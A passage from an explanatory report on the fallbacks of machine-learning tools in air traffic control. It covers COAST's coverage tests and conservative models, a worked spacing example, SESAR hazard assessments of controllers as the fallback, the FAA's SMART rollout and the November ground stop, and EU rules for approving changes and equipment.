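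| Landings in the group | Failures allowed | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

With little data, the test mostly rejects good models but seldom passes bad ones. If a model's true error rate is 2%, the chance of 300 landings without a failure is about 0.2%.

EASA explains the tolerances as a way to avoid too sharp a cut-off, but they are also needed because the buffer model is trained to meet the 1% target exactly. If training succeeds perfectly, 1% of pairs fall below the lowest reference time, so 3,000 landings typically contain 30 failures and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.4%. Without a tolerance, a perfectly trained buffer would pass only about one time in twenty. Engineers must therefore either allow a tolerance of several tenths of a percentage point or train the buffer for a stricter quantile, such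 as 0.995, which would put it in the same position as the model in the table. The problem is milder where one of the other two reference times requires a longer distance, because the 1% target then has some slack.

The calculation also treats each landing as an independent trial. Three hundred landings on a few windy days share much of their error, so they provide less evidence than 300 independent landings would.

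### What an uncovered pair gets

The strategy selector is a decision tree that combines the coverage results. According to De Petris and colleagues, a flight qualifies if its airline and aircraft type have both passed. A pair qualifies if both flights qualify and the runway, the combination of the two wake categories and the wind have also passed. Any other pair goes to the conservative models. Llobet Lopez's diagram of the tool marks the trajectory and buffer models as learned and the decision trees as ordinary software, so engineers can check the choice line by line.

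The tool calculates the conservative time to fly from the aircraft type's average airspeed in a given band of surface headwind and the expected wind along the approach. The caution comes from the buffer rather than this average. The buffer is a high quantile of those observed on the training flights for each combination of leader type, follower wake category and headwind band. If a type is too rare for an average, the tool uses the worst case of its wake category. For the final mark, the worst case is presumably the fastest follower, since it arrives soonest.

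The conservative models have a weakness: they take over where there is the least evidence. Forty landings of an aircraft type are too few to demonstrate a 1% error rate for any model, learned or not. A category's worst case is also only the worst on record, so a new type that flies its approach faster than every recorded one would get too little spacing. The case for the fallback in such groups therefore rests mainly on engineering judgement.

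De Petris and colleagues address part of this in the final check. Engineers calculate marks for real landings not used in any earlier step and compare the error rates with the targets, overall and by type of pair and wind. They also run the tool on artificial cases, including aircraft types and winds that rarely occur, and compare its marks with those from an analytical model that uses only aircraft type and wind. The COAST marks should be tighter than the analytical ones in common cases and wider in rare ones. Finally, the engineers change the training data slightly to see whether the marks stay stable.

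EASA's list of requirements includes that comparison but does not specify how closely the two must agree. It has only a placeholder, "the real criteria should be defined here", which an airport adopting the method would have to fill in.

### Seven steps to a mark

EASA breaks the calculation of the final mark into seven steps. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an A320 follows a heavy jet in strong wind. The distance minimum is 5 miles, the reference times are those used above, and the radar minimum, the closest that two aircraft may be on radar, is 3 miles.

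1. The strategy selector looks up the coverage results for the pair. Here all of them are positive, so the tool uses the learned models.
2. The time-to-fly model predicts the A320's time from each distance. In this wind it is 28 seconds per mile throughout.
3. The tool converts each required time into a first estimate of the distance. It also works out the A320's average speed over the 5 miles, which the buffer models need as an input.
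4. The buffer models calculate four buffers, one for each reference time and one for runway occupancy, the time the leader needs to land and leave the runway.
5. The tool adds the buffers to the first estimates.
6. It takes the largest of the three wake distances, or the distance minimum if that is smaller.
7. It compares this wake distance with the radar minimum and the runway occupancy distance, and displays the largest.

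| Constraint | Required time | First estimate | Buffer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reference time | 122 s | 4.36 miles | 0.00 miles | 4.36 miles |
| 10% reference time | 114 s | 4.07 miles | 0.36 miles | 4.43 miles |
| 1% reference time | 106 s | 3.79 miles | 0.68 miles | 4.47 miles |
| Runway occupancy | 65 s | 2.32 miles | 0.40 miles | 2.72 miles |

The largest wake distance is 4.47 miles, which is below the 5-mile minimum and above both 3 and 2.72, so the controller sees a mark at about 4.5 miles. This saves about 15 seconds for the pair compared with fixed spacing. If the A320's airline had failed its coverage test, the same steps would run with conservative values. Buffers half a mile larger would put the mark at 4.97 miles, and slightly larger ones would reach the 5-mile cap.

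### Which errors the limits stop

Steps 6 and 7 apply whatever the models return. They work very differently in the two directions.

If the model predicts that the A320 will fly faster than it does, or if a buffer is far too large, the mark moves back, but the cap stops it at 5 miles, the distance controllers would have used without the tool. However large the error, its only effect is fewer landings.

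Because of the cap, the tool also falls short of its own time targets in some winds, by design. In a tailwind, an aircraft might need only 22 seconds per mile, so a 122-second target would require more than 5.5 miles. The tool still shows 5 miles, which gives 110 seconds. Controllers already accept that time when they apply the distance minimum, so the claim that the tool is as safe as before still holds, but the tool does not literally meet its target "in any wind condition".

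The dangerous errors are in the other direction. Suppose the headwind has dropped without the tool registering it, and the A320 takes 24.5 seconds per mile instead of 28. At 4.47 miles it lands about 110 seconds behind the heavy jet, which is below the 10% reference time. The targets allow this for one pair, but if it happens to every pair for an hour, all of them are below a time that only a tenth should fall below.

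A larger error shows how low the lower limit is. If the model returned 45 seconds per mile, which implies a ground speed of 80 knots that no airliner flies on a normal approach, the three wake distances would all come out at about 3 miles or less. The controller would see a mark at 3 miles for a pair that needs 5 in light wind. The runway occupancy distance would not prevent this, because the tool computes it from the same time-to-fly prediction and the error would shorten it too. Only the radar minimum is independent of the learned models.

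EASA lists three hazards for the tool: wake encounters, runway collisions and mid-air collisions. The radar minimum limits the risk of a mid-air collision regardless of the model, but no equivalent limit protects against wakes once the spacing goes below the fixed wake minimum. A floor would be easy to add. For instance, the tool could reject any predicted ground speed that the aircraft type could not fly in the reported wind, and use the distance minimum for that pair instead. None of EASA's fifteen requirements for the final mark calls for such a check during the calculation.

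The limits do nothing, either, if the tool stops and both marks vanish, which leaves the spacing to the controllers.

### Two sister tools

EUROCONTROL applied the same approach to departures and to wake measurements. The departure tool shows the tower controller a countdown to when the next aircraft may be cleared for take-off. According to De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Supporting Enhanced Optimized Spacing Delivery between Consecutive Departing Aircraft*, an earlier version relied on analytical models. The machine-learning version has four models of the aircraft's path, covering time on the runway, distance on the runway, climb and airspeed, and a separate buffer model.

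The wake tool shortens the minimum spacing between arrivals when atmospheric conditions allow. It learns from laser measurements of the wakes behind earlier flights and from weather data. One model predicts when both wakes of an aircraft will have drifted a set distance from the runway centreline, and another predicts when both will have weakened below a set strength.

| Tool | How it decides whether to use the learned models | Fallback |
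|---|---|---|
| Arrival spacing (COAST) | Measured error rates for groups of pairs | Average airspeed by type and headwind band, with large buffers; worst case of the category for rare types |
| Departure countdown | Measured error rates for groups of pairs | Average by type and headwind band for each path model, with large buffers; worst case of the category for rare types |
| Wake-based reduction | A learned "support model" that judges whether training data exist for similar winds | No reduction: the ordinary distance minimum |

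The wake tool has the most convincing fallback, which is the existing distance minimum. Controllers already know it, and its safety does not depend on any statistic from the training data. A provider that reverts to it for a pair of aircraft gives up the tool's whole benefit for that pair, but that benefit was an extra. For departures, the fallback is still a model, and its safety depends on whether the averages and buffers are right.

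The way the wake tool decides is less convincing than the way the other two tools do, because their coverage functions count actual errors. The wake tool's support model checks whether there were enough data in similar winds, and a model can be wrong even in conditions that are common in its data.

The wake tool also combines its predictions in a riskier way than COAST. It takes the shorter of two times, whereas COAST takes the longest of three wake distances. Taking the shorter time is logical because a wake that has drifted away is harmless even if it is still strong, but it means that an error in either model can shorten the result on its own. For example, if the drift model returns 70 seconds and the strength model 95, and the crosswind then drops, the wake may still be on the centreline after 70 seconds and stay dangerous until 95.

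De Petris and colleagues had tested the two sister tools less extensively when they wrote, checking each on independent flights from one airport but not on artificial rare cases.

Countdown tools can also start without machine learning. The Straits Times' *New tool to ensure safe aircraft separation being tested in S'pore* (2026) describes a prototype for Changi Airport that calculates the gap between departures and shows the tower a countdown. The minimum gaps range from 60 to 180 seconds across 49 combinations of aircraft. For example, an A320 must wait 100 seconds after a Boeing 777. Singapore's aviation authority plans to add artificial intelligence in the next phase. A table of the 49 gaps would then be a natural fallback, if the new system keeps it.

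### One airline, two aircraft types

De Petris and colleagues admit that the selector treats airline, aircraft type and other features as independent, which they call a strong and usually unrealistic assumption. In their example, an airline flies type A often and type B rarely. The model is very good on A and very bad on B, so the airline as a whole may fail its test even though its A flights alone would have passed.

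Suppose the airline has 2,000 landings by type A with 4 failures, and 200 by type B with 40. Its overall error rate is 44 in 2,200, or 2%, which is too high to pass. All its flights then get conservative spacing, including the 2,000 type A landings, on which the learned model is wrong only 0.2% of the time. The paper states that uncovered pairs are "by definition rare enough" to have little effect on performance, but its own example contradicts this, because most of the flights it sends to the fallback are common ones.

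That mistake only wastes capacity, but the same assumption can also hide a failure. Suppose airline X flies type B in an unusual way, and the model fails on 10 of its 50 landings with that type. The model also fails on 9 of 3,000 type B landings by other airlines, and on 9 of airline X's 3,000 landings with other types. Type B and airline X then each have 19 failures in 3,050 landings, or 0.6%, with an upper bound of about 0.9%, so both pass without any tolerance. The tool will use the learned model for every type B flight of airline X, although the model is wrong on a fifth of them.

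The final check may miss this because EASA requires separate results by wake category, wind and the most common follower types, but not for each type within each airline.

De Petris and colleagues propose fixing this with a single coverage function for airline and type together. The 50 landings would then form their own group and go to the conservative models for lack of evidence. But combining features takes more data. With 15 aircraft types, 20 airlines, 2 runways and 5 wind bands, there are 3,000 combinations, so an airport with 200,000 recorded landings would average 67 per combination. Without a tolerance, a group needs 299 landings. A compromise would be to test combinations only for the features that experts expect to interact, such as airline and type, and keep the rest separate.

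### No check after calibration

The framework covers training, testing and the rules for using the models. De Petris and colleagues state that it has no component for monitoring the models in live operation. EASA notes that the subsystem for the final mark does not record operational data, and expects whoever integrates the software into an air traffic control system to provide for that recording.

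A coverage result therefore describes past flights. Like a learned climb rate, it goes out of date when an airline changes its procedures, but the tool will still list the airline as covered. The conservative models' averages also come from past flights, so they have the same problem, although their larger buffers leave more room for such changes.

Monitoring would be easier here than for Curtain's climb rates. After each landing, the radar track shows how long the follower took over its last few miles. An engineer can use that to calculate what the time separation would have been if it had been exactly on its mark, even when the controller left more space. COAST already does this calculation on past flights to train its buffers. For a type with 30 landings a day, a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 5% means three failures every two days instead of about one a week, so a daily count would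 show the change within days. The provider could then withdraw coverage for that type until the models had learned the new behaviour.

### Since 2022

Time-based separation has spread slowly. According to SESAR Deployment Manager's *Time-Based Separation at Heathrow Airport*, Heathrow was the first airport in the world to use it and has done so since March 2015. The ATM Master Plan (2022) implementation report still lists Heathrow as the only airport to have completed the change, with seven others working on it. Cappellazzo adds Amsterdam and Gatwick, and lists airports such as Vienna, Dublin, Zurich and Paris Charles de Gaulle as having interest or plans.

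There is much less evidence about COAST itself. Cappellazzo presents it as a way to calibrate the tools, and neither Cappellazzo nor Cramet names an airport that runs its models. *Separation delivery tool increases capacity in the arrival stream*, from SESAR JU, the European research partnership for air traffic management, reports seven simulation exercises for airports in France, Denmark, Spain and Austria, in which the two-mark tool proved workable and acceptable. Those exercises tested how controllers work with the marks under different separation rules, so they don't show how often a learned model places a mark too close.

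The best operational figure comes from Schiphol, where SESAR JU reports three to six more landings an hour on each runway in high winds. The airport uses a tool called Intelligent Approach, which relies on wind data sent down by the aircraft. It introduced new wake categories at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the spacing calculation.

Still, the figure helps to estimate the capacity lost when COAST uses its fallback. De Petris and colleagues expect the learned model to gain up to 5% in light wind, or about two landings an hour at a rate of 36, which Cappellazzo equates with an average gap of 100 seconds. Schiphol's gain in high winds probably comes mostly from converting time into distance, which a conservative model also does. A pair that falls back to the conservative model in a strong headwind should therefore keep much of the benefit, which a return to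 fixed distances would lose. The total loss depends on the share of pairs that fail the coverage tests, which neither EASA nor De Petris and colleagues publish.

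## The controller as fallback

COAST's conservative models help only while the spacing tool is running. If the tool stops, the marks disappear and controllers have to space the aircraft themselves, as they did before the tool existed. They can probably do this well enough when they can see that something has failed. But if a mark stays on the screen in the wrong place, they will most likely follow it.

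### Missing marks and wrong marks

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-04 SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2022) contains a safety assessment by EUROCONTROL and NATS of arrival spacing with target distance indicators. The hazards it lists concern the indicators and the people who use them, so they apply whether a formula or a learned model places the indicators. According to a companion volume on departures, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-06 SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2022), the analysts check that the operation is safe when everything works, including in unusual conditions, and then look at failures inside the system.

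Failures were classified by how close two aircraft might get. Class 1 is an accident. In class 3a, the aircraft are more than half a nautical mile short of the required separation, and a wake encounter becomes more likely. In class 3b, they are at most half a nautical mile short, and the controller restores the separation.

| What fails | Class | What the controllers do |
|---|---|---|
| The mark for one aircraft is missing | 3b | Before the turn onto final approach, use the distance minimum for that pair. On final approach, let the aircraft continue if it is stable at 160 knots and behind its initial mark; otherwise send it around |
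| The marks for several or all aircraft are missing | 3b | Apply the same test to aircraft on final approach, break off others where necessary, and return to distance minima without marks |
| The tool loses its wind data | 3b | Return to distance minima with the final mark only, or keep both marks with a cautious wind assumed |
| The tool loses the arrival order | 3b | Use the marks of aircraft already on final approach, and distance minima for the rest |
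| The wind data are wrong | 3a | After an alert, use the marks that the tool recalculates, or leave the wind-dependent mode |
| The arrival order in the tool is wrong | 3a | Correct the order, if an alert or a check reveals the error |
| The marks are wrong for another reason, such as a wrong aircraft type | 3a | If someone notices, return to distance minima without marks or send the aircraft around |
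| The tool is in the wrong separation mode | 3a | Supervisors reconsider the mode after a wind alert or several wake reports from pilots |

Elsewhere the report gives class 3a for the loss of all marks, but this is probably an error, because the frequency limit it sets fits class 3b.

Those limits show how much the analysts expected of the controllers. At an airport with 135,000 landings a year, the limits allow the loss of several or all marks to bring aircraft slightly too close (class 3b) about once a fortnight. They allow unnoticed wrong marks to bring aircraft much too close (class 3a) only about once in four years, which is a hundred times stricter. The scheme allows class 3a events only a fiftieth as often as class 3b events, and the analysts halved the figure again because a wrong tool may affect more pairs of aircraft before anyone notices. The limits cover wake risk only, since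 the corresponding scheme for mid-air collisions had no figures yet.

The analysts gave controllers almost no credit for catching a wrong mark. According to their fault tree, controllers can see only gross errors unless the tool shows ordinary distance minima. A controller who knows that an A320 needs 5 miles behind a heavy jet will notice a mark at 4, but with time-based marks, 4 miles may be correct in a strong wind. A wrong wind forecast is also easier to spot in distance mode, where the initial mark is too close but the final mark is right. One follower after another then crosses the final mark as its leader slows down. In time mode both marks are wrong, so nothing on the screen looks odd.

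At a workshop in January 2019, Air France pilots told the project team that they had neither the means nor the time to verify separation and would follow the controller's instructions, so pilots do not provide a second check.

This makes it especially valuable that the tool is required to show no mark, and to give a visual warning, when it lacks the information to calculate one. Controllers then face a missing mark, which they can handle, instead of a possibly wrong one. When the climb predictor's library replaces an invalid input, it can do the opposite and produce a wrong prediction instead of none.

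It is also hard to show that a learned model meets the strict limit. To show with 95% confidence that wrong marks occur in fewer than two in a million approaches, a provider would need about 1.5 million landings without a failure, or eleven years of traffic at the airport above. COAST's coverage tests cannot show this, because they aim at error rates of 1% or more and count shortfalls of any size. In the earlier example of an airline that flies one type unusually, the model failed on 10 of 50 landings. If each of those errors put an aircraft more than half a mile too close, the ten would equal the number the limit allows in nearly forty years. The SESAR assessment leaves numerical targets for the equipment to the companies that build it.

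### Going back to fixed distances

When only the wind data fail, the tool can still draw marks at the distance minimum. When the whole tool fails, controllers have to measure the gaps themselves, and some aircraft will already be closer together than the distance minimum.

The A320 in the earlier example is 4.47 miles behind a heavy jet in a strong headwind. When the controller returns to fixed distances, the minimum is 5 miles, so the A320 is immediately about half a mile too close. But the wind has not changed, and the time between the two aircraft is still what the tool intended. The procedure therefore lets the A320 land if it is stable on the approach. A go-around would not fix a real safety problem, and the controller would have to fit the aircraft into the sequence again.

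This reasoning does not hold if the change happens because the wind has dropped. The gap is then too short in both time and distance, and under the assessment, controllers are expected to correct it, with a go-around if necessary.

Aircraft that have not yet turned onto final approach need more room, and the extra distance accumulates from one aircraft to the next. NATS staff told a 2018 workshop that if the tool fails at Heathrow, controllers add one mile to the distance minimum to allow for the gap shrinking as the leader slows. In the A320 example, that makes the new gap 6 miles. If the gap shrinks by 0.7 miles, the initial mark was at about 5.2 miles, so each gap has to grow by about 0.8 miles. The first aircraft has to drop back 0.8 miles, the second 1.6 and the fifth 4, which takes nearly two minutes at 28 seconds a mile. Controllers can lengthen the route of an aircraft that is still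 far out, but they may have to break off the approach of one that is about to turn.

The assessment is unclear about how many approaches controllers would break off. Its hazard table calls for a go-around or break-off for every aircraft that is not stable on final approach, while the matching requirement applies this to "one or several". The difference matters on a busy evening because each aircraft that breaks off rejoins the queue.

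Controllers at the workshop expected to make a sudden change on their own, since consulting the supervisor might take too long. They also wanted to know whether a fault or a colleague had removed the marks. Restoring the marks also requires a decision. In Vienna, a central control service gives permission to resume after a degraded mode.

For a planned change, the approach and tower supervisors agree on it and name the first aircraft the new rule applies to, for example at least two minutes before that aircraft intercepts the final approach. Aircraft ahead of it keep their old marks. Planned changes should take place outside peak hours, and the software may switch time-based spacing off but never on.

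Safety criterion SAC#F3 requires that choosing the wrong mode, or handling a change of mode badly, not raise the probability that two aircraft get too close without anyone managing the situation. An airport that has always used one set of distances has no modes to confuse, so the criterion, read strictly, would allow no such events. The numerical limit derived from it, however, allows one about every four years at the airport with 135,000 landings.

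The evidence for meeting the criterion is thin. In a EUROCONTROL simulation of Paris Charles de Gaulle, controllers could handle a change of mode safely if they had advance warning and could limit the flow of arrivals beforehand. But according to the assessment's list of limitations, the exercises did not cover whether controllers can deliver aircraft safely during and after a change, planned or not, or a return to distance minima for a single aircraft. According to the same list, something called THALIN 3 has since considered the changes of mode, but the list gives no results.

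### What the controller must still be able to do

The distance table is the easiest part when the scheme has six wake categories, because there are at most 36 combinations of leader and follower, and controllers who use them every day know them by heart. The newer European scheme sets a separation for each pair of aircraft types, and its latest version covers 103 types, or 10,609 combinations. That is too many to memorise, so controllers cannot use the scheme without marks and have to return to the coarser table. The coarser table generally requires larger gaps, so more capacity is lost than the headwind alone would explain. The assessment requires a look-up table at the working position, a distance-measuring tool on the screen, and the aircraft type and wake category in every label.

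Compression is harder to handle. EASA notes that controllers were never trained to work out the initial target distance, which is a new quantity, but the SESAR assessment says that without the initial mark they will manage compression "as per today operations". Both can be true, because an experienced controller leaves some extra room behind a leader that will slow down early but has never had to calculate it for each pair. Heathrow's extra mile avoids the calculation. It is more than enough in the example above, where the gap shrinks by 0.7 miles, but it wastes space when both aircraft slow at the same rate.

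A controller who has trained only with the marks may not have learned even the rough allowance. The assessment therefore requires regular training in vectoring aircraft without marks and in handling the loss of one or all of them.

The marks save the most distance in strong headwinds, when an airport most needs the capacity, so a failure then leaves the largest difference between the gaps on the screen and those the controller has to provide. The assessment assumes that a failure during such a peak will briefly bring at least one pair of aircraft too close together. In the Paris debriefings, controllers judged that they could cope with losing all the marks by using more than the usual separation and accepting a temporary increase in work. They compared it to starting low-visibility procedures, which they do in normal operations.

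Controllers get less practice at handling failures as the tool becomes more reliable. Suppose the marks fail 27 times a year, about as often as the limit allows if every failure brings two aircraft slightly too close, and 60 controllers share the work equally. Each controller would face a failure about once every two years. If the tool became ten times as reliable, each would face one about every 22 years and could practise only in the simulator.

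### How people perform when an aid fails

EUROCONTROL's simulations compared controllers with and without marks, mostly while everything worked. The results generally favoured the marks. In the Paris exercise, several pairs were more than 0.25 miles too close without the tool, and none were with it. On one side of the airport, 5% of pairs without the tool were more than half a mile too close, but this overstates the tool's benefit because the exercise had no tower controller there to order go-arounds. In a Spanish simulation, there were 4% more infringements when controllers used the new separations, but technical problems left only two scenarios to compare. The SESAR Joint Undertaking acknowledges that the runs were too few for firm conclusions.

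After one of these simulations, an exercise on time-based spacing, controllers said that someone working with the marks might become less aware of the distances between aircraft and might make mistakes if the marks disappeared. In the Paris exercise, controllers handling one of two arrival streams concentrated on their initial marks and checked the altitude of aircraft in the other stream less consistently than before. Neither exercise measured how controllers perform in a failure, because the teams only discussed the loss of marks in debriefings.

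Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft, including a case where it failed. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it missed a conflict, they were worse at detecting that conflict than when they worked without the aid, and eye-tracking linked their poorer detection to less attention to the radar display. The experiment is two decades old and concerned conflict warnings, so it gives no failure rate for today's spacing tools. But it supports the assumption that few controllers would notice a wrong mark.

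Some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. If controllers are similar, they could still turn and slow aircraft after years with the marks, but would be less sure how much room each pair needs.

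### A warning that comes in addition

Unlike the spacing tool, the go-around predictor from the SafeOPS project gives advice about an event that controllers already handle without it. If the predictor stops, the tower loses only a warning.

The project's controllers asked for 90% confidence, which is demanding. Suppose it means that nine out of ten warnings must be right. If three approaches in a thousand end in a go-around and the model catches two of the three, it can raise a false alarm on only about one in 4,500 ordinary approaches. A tower controller who handles 40 landings an hour would get a warning about every 11 hours of work and a false one about every 110. So few warnings would be pleasant to work with, but they would give each controller little experience for judging the predictor.

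False alarms also cost trust. After enough of them, a controller may ignore the next warning, which could be a correct one.

When the predictor misses a go-around, the controller is no worse off than today only if they still watch the approach as closely. An event tree, which multiplies the probabilities along each branch, can show how much this matters. In an example with invented figures, controllers without a predictor react late to 1% of go-arounds, or 10 in 1,000. The predictor warns of 667 of the 1,000, and the warning cuts late reactions to 0.2%, or about 1. If controllers watch as closely as before, they still react late to 1% of the 333 it misses, or about 3. The total falls from 10 to between 4 and 5.

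Suppose controllers come to treat no warning as a sign that the aircraft will land. If their late rate on the missed go-arounds rises from 1% to 2.6%, the total is back at 10 and the benefit is gone. At 4%, the tower would be worse off than without the predictor. Reliance develops over months of use, so asking controllers which errors they would accept can't show whether this would happen. A trial would have to include unannounced misses after controllers had got used to the warnings.

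### The case for a person and the case against

A controller has more options than any programmed fallback. Software that returns to a cautious model can only lengthen the gap between aircraft. A controller can also slow one aircraft, turn another, ask a crew to keep visual separation, send an aircraft to a parallel runway where the layout permits, or ask colleagues to hold traffic further out. British staff coped in this way with the flight-plan failure of 2023, although nobody had foreseen the faulty plan that caused it.

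Controllers also do not share the model's training data. If a new aircraft type makes a learned speed model fail, the type is unfamiliar to controllers too, but they can still measure the aircraft's position on the radar.

This independence has limits, because the controller and the tool share some inputs. If a flight plan lists the wrong aircraft type, the tool calculates the wrong gap and the screen label shows the wrong type, so a controller who returns to the distance table will look up the wrong row. The SESAR assessment deals with this by having the crew state the aircraft type on first contact or send it by data link, so the controller can check the label against information that comes from the cockpit rather than the flight plan.

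The main argument against relying on a person is that there may be too little time. An aircraft flying the last five miles at 28 seconds a mile lands in 140 seconds. In that time, the controller has to notice the failure, work out the right distance, decide whether the aircraft may continue and give the instruction, and the crew has to carry it out. A controller can notice at a glance that the mark has vanished, but may never notice that it is wrong if it looks believable.

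A controller also cannot replace the tool for every aircraft at once. Unlike a cautious model, a controller takes longer per pair when handling forty pairs than when handling one, and the failures that matter most, such as a lost wind feed or a stopped tool, affect every pair. The remedy is to reduce the number of arrivals, so flow managers are part of the fallback. A provider that schedules arrivals to the tool's full capacity should therefore work out in advance how many it can accept without the marks and how quickly it can reduce traffic to that number.

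On balance, a controller is a good fallback for a tool that fails visibly and for one aircraft at a time. Protection against wrong marks has to come from the automatic checks, the minimum distances, and the wind and speed alerts. The provider cannot count that protection twice by also assuming that someone will notice a wrong mark.

### EASA's guidance on errors and failures

The second issue of EASA's guidance on machine learning distinguishes errors, which people make while using a system, from failures, which happen in the system.

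EASA's approach to errors is to make it less likely that the design misleads the user or that mistakes arise from how the person and the system share the work. The system should tolerate the errors that still occur and let the user detect them and correct them efficiently. With the spacing tool, a typical error is to turn the wrong aircraft towards a mark. Suppose the tool has set a gap of 4 miles for a heavy jet behind another heavy jet, and the controller puts an A320 there instead, which needs 5 miles. The SESAR requirements fit EASA's approach well. They include an alert when the aircraft that turns is not the next one in the tool's list, and the controller then corrects the order.

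When a failure occurs, the system should diagnose the problem, tell the user what matters, propose a solution, and help the user carry it out. It should also log failures for later analysis, and the user should know that it does. The SESAR tool meets some of these requirements. It has to tell supervisors and controllers the source of a failure, and the look-up tables and measuring tool help them return to distance minima.

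The guidance is most useful for failures that the system can recognise. When a learned speed model returns a believable wrong value, it reports no fault, so the system cannot diagnose the problem or propose a solution. Diagnosis is also difficult when the tool itself has stopped, and the message then has to come from separate monitoring software. Proposed solutions can also lead to over-reliance. If the tool suggests "continue the approach" for each aircraft after a failure, controllers under pressure may accept the suggestion without checking the gap.

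### SMART

The FAA's SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is a clear current example of a large predictive system with people as its fallback. The FAA tried it around Washington from September 2026 and extended it to all 22 en-route control centres on 10 November. According to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*, the $875 million system combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. It shows where aircraft are going, how much traffic the airspace can take, and where weather or congestion may cause trouble.

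A team near Washington reviews the data and sends its analysis to the FAA's command centre, which sends recommendations to controllers across the country. No output goes straight to a pilot, and controllers can accept or reject the recommendations (Barrientos, 2026, *Three Days After Expanding Its SMART Planning Platform Nationwide*). Several people therefore see a forecast before it affects a flight, and they have more time than a controller with an aircraft on final approach. But each of them may assume that the previous one has checked it. A forecast of 40 flights in a sector that will receive 46 looks reasonable to each of them, and the controllers in the sector may be the first to see the error.

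Boston 25 News and Barrientos describe SMART's inputs and the people who review its output, but not how it behaves when it fails. They leave out details that would matter to specialists in the command centre, such as whether the display shows that a data stream has stopped or keeps using old data, and whether the specialists still have, and practise with, the tools they used before SMART. If staffing data stopped arriving for one control centre, a system that kept the last value might go on recommending traffic for a shift that had already lost two controllers.

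House Democrats raised related concerns before the national launch, and in a letter of 13 October they asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. According to Boston 25 News, they wrote that frontline safety staff had apparently had little or no input into its development and had received limited training. They also feared that the system might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually refers to false statements by language models.

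The concern about training is the more serious of the two. The reviewers are the protection against invented or wrong figures, and they can catch them only if they know what a normal forecast looks like and when to doubt one. The SESAR assessment requires controllers and supervisors to be fully trained before the spacing tool goes into use. If the letter is right, the FAA extended SMART to the whole country with less preparation than that.

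Three days after the extension, on Friday 13 November, the FAA stopped departures nationwide for about four hours. It blamed a telecommunications outage that affected the en-route centres. By 8 p.m. Eastern time, airlines had cancelled 5,000 flights and delayed more than 10,000, according to WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026). Aircraft already in the air could still land.

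Officials found no link between SMART and the outage, though the timing had led people to suspect one. Carr's *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that day that there was no initial indication of a link, but that officials were looking into it and could not rule anything out. Air Space Intelligence, which makes SMART, denied any connection, and the FAA later said that SMART was not the cause. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed the outage to a project to replace old copper wiring, which sent too much data and overwhelmed the network. When Barrientos wrote, the authorities had not published a completed investigation.

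The ground stop was also a human fallback at national scale. When controllers could no longer rely on their communications, the FAA kept people safe by stopping traffic. SMART's reviewers could not have helped, because centres that cannot coordinate flights have little use for a forecast. If SMART's data travel over the same network that the specialists use to reach the control centres, an outage like this might disable both the predictor and its fallback. Barrientos argues that a full investigation should examine the router logs, the volume of network traffic before and after SMART's activation, and how the backup equipment performed.

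## Rules, standards and monitoring in service

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires every air traffic provider to have contingency plans for all its services, covering events that seriously degrade or interrupt them. It does not specify how much service a plan must preserve. The United Kingdom kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the European Union, so NATS had this duty when its flight-plan software stopped in August 2023. Its fallback, entering flight data by hand, could handle only a small fraction of normal traffic.

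A contingency plan helps only once somebody has recognised the failure. Staff notice if a learned predictor stops, but if it returns climb rates 5% too low for every flight, the services keep running and nobody has a reason to open the plan. Protection against wrong predictions therefore depends mostly on what a provider must demonstrate before it changes its system.

### Approval of a change

Before changing its functional system, a provider must notify its competent authority (usually a national regulator, but EASA for the Network Manager) and inform the other providers that the change affects. It may put the change into service only with a valid argument that the change meets the legal standard. The authority doesn't examine every argument, but it must examine one that is likely to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider if the possible consequences are severe enough to make the combination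 significant. A provider's first learned predictor will nearly always count as unfamiliar.

If a change affects several providers, they must agree on which assumptions and mitigations they share, and each may rely only on those. EUROCONTROL largely avoided the need for such agreement on the climb predictor by not relying on anything control centres might do to reduce risk. Avoiding it is harder for a provider using the spacing tool, because the tool needs wind data and aircraft types that may come from other organisations.

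Retraining a model is also a change. In *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, EASA said it would not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers would retrain models offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process. A provider that retrains every three months therefore makes four changes a year. Regulation 2017/373 makes this easier by having the authority approve the provider's general procedures for managing changes. Even so, a new aircraft type will fly for some time before an updated model can handle it, and the fallback has to cover that type until then.

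### Developer, equipment maker and provider

Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 sets out three routes to approval for air traffic management equipment. Equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft or talk to pilots needs a certificate from EASA. For equipment that sends or receives communication, navigation or surveillance signals, such as a radar, the maker declares that the design complies. For most other equipment, the service provider issues a statement of compliance or asks an approved organisation to do so. Regulation (EU) 2023/1769 sets the conditions under which EASA approves the organisations that design and produce such equipment.

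A spacing tool's marks help controllers separate aircraft, so the tool probably needs a certificate. Flow-management software would more likely need only a statement of compliance.

Neither regulation defines a separate role for the developer of a learned model. Suppose EUROCONTROL trains speed models for an airport, a manufacturer builds them into the controllers' display, and the local provider uses the display. The manufacturer is responsible for the design and its defects, while the provider is responsible for the change assessment, the contingency plan, the controllers' training and the monitoring. Both need EUROCONTROL's error rates and a description of its training data, but they have to secure these by contract unless EUROCONTROL is the approved designer.

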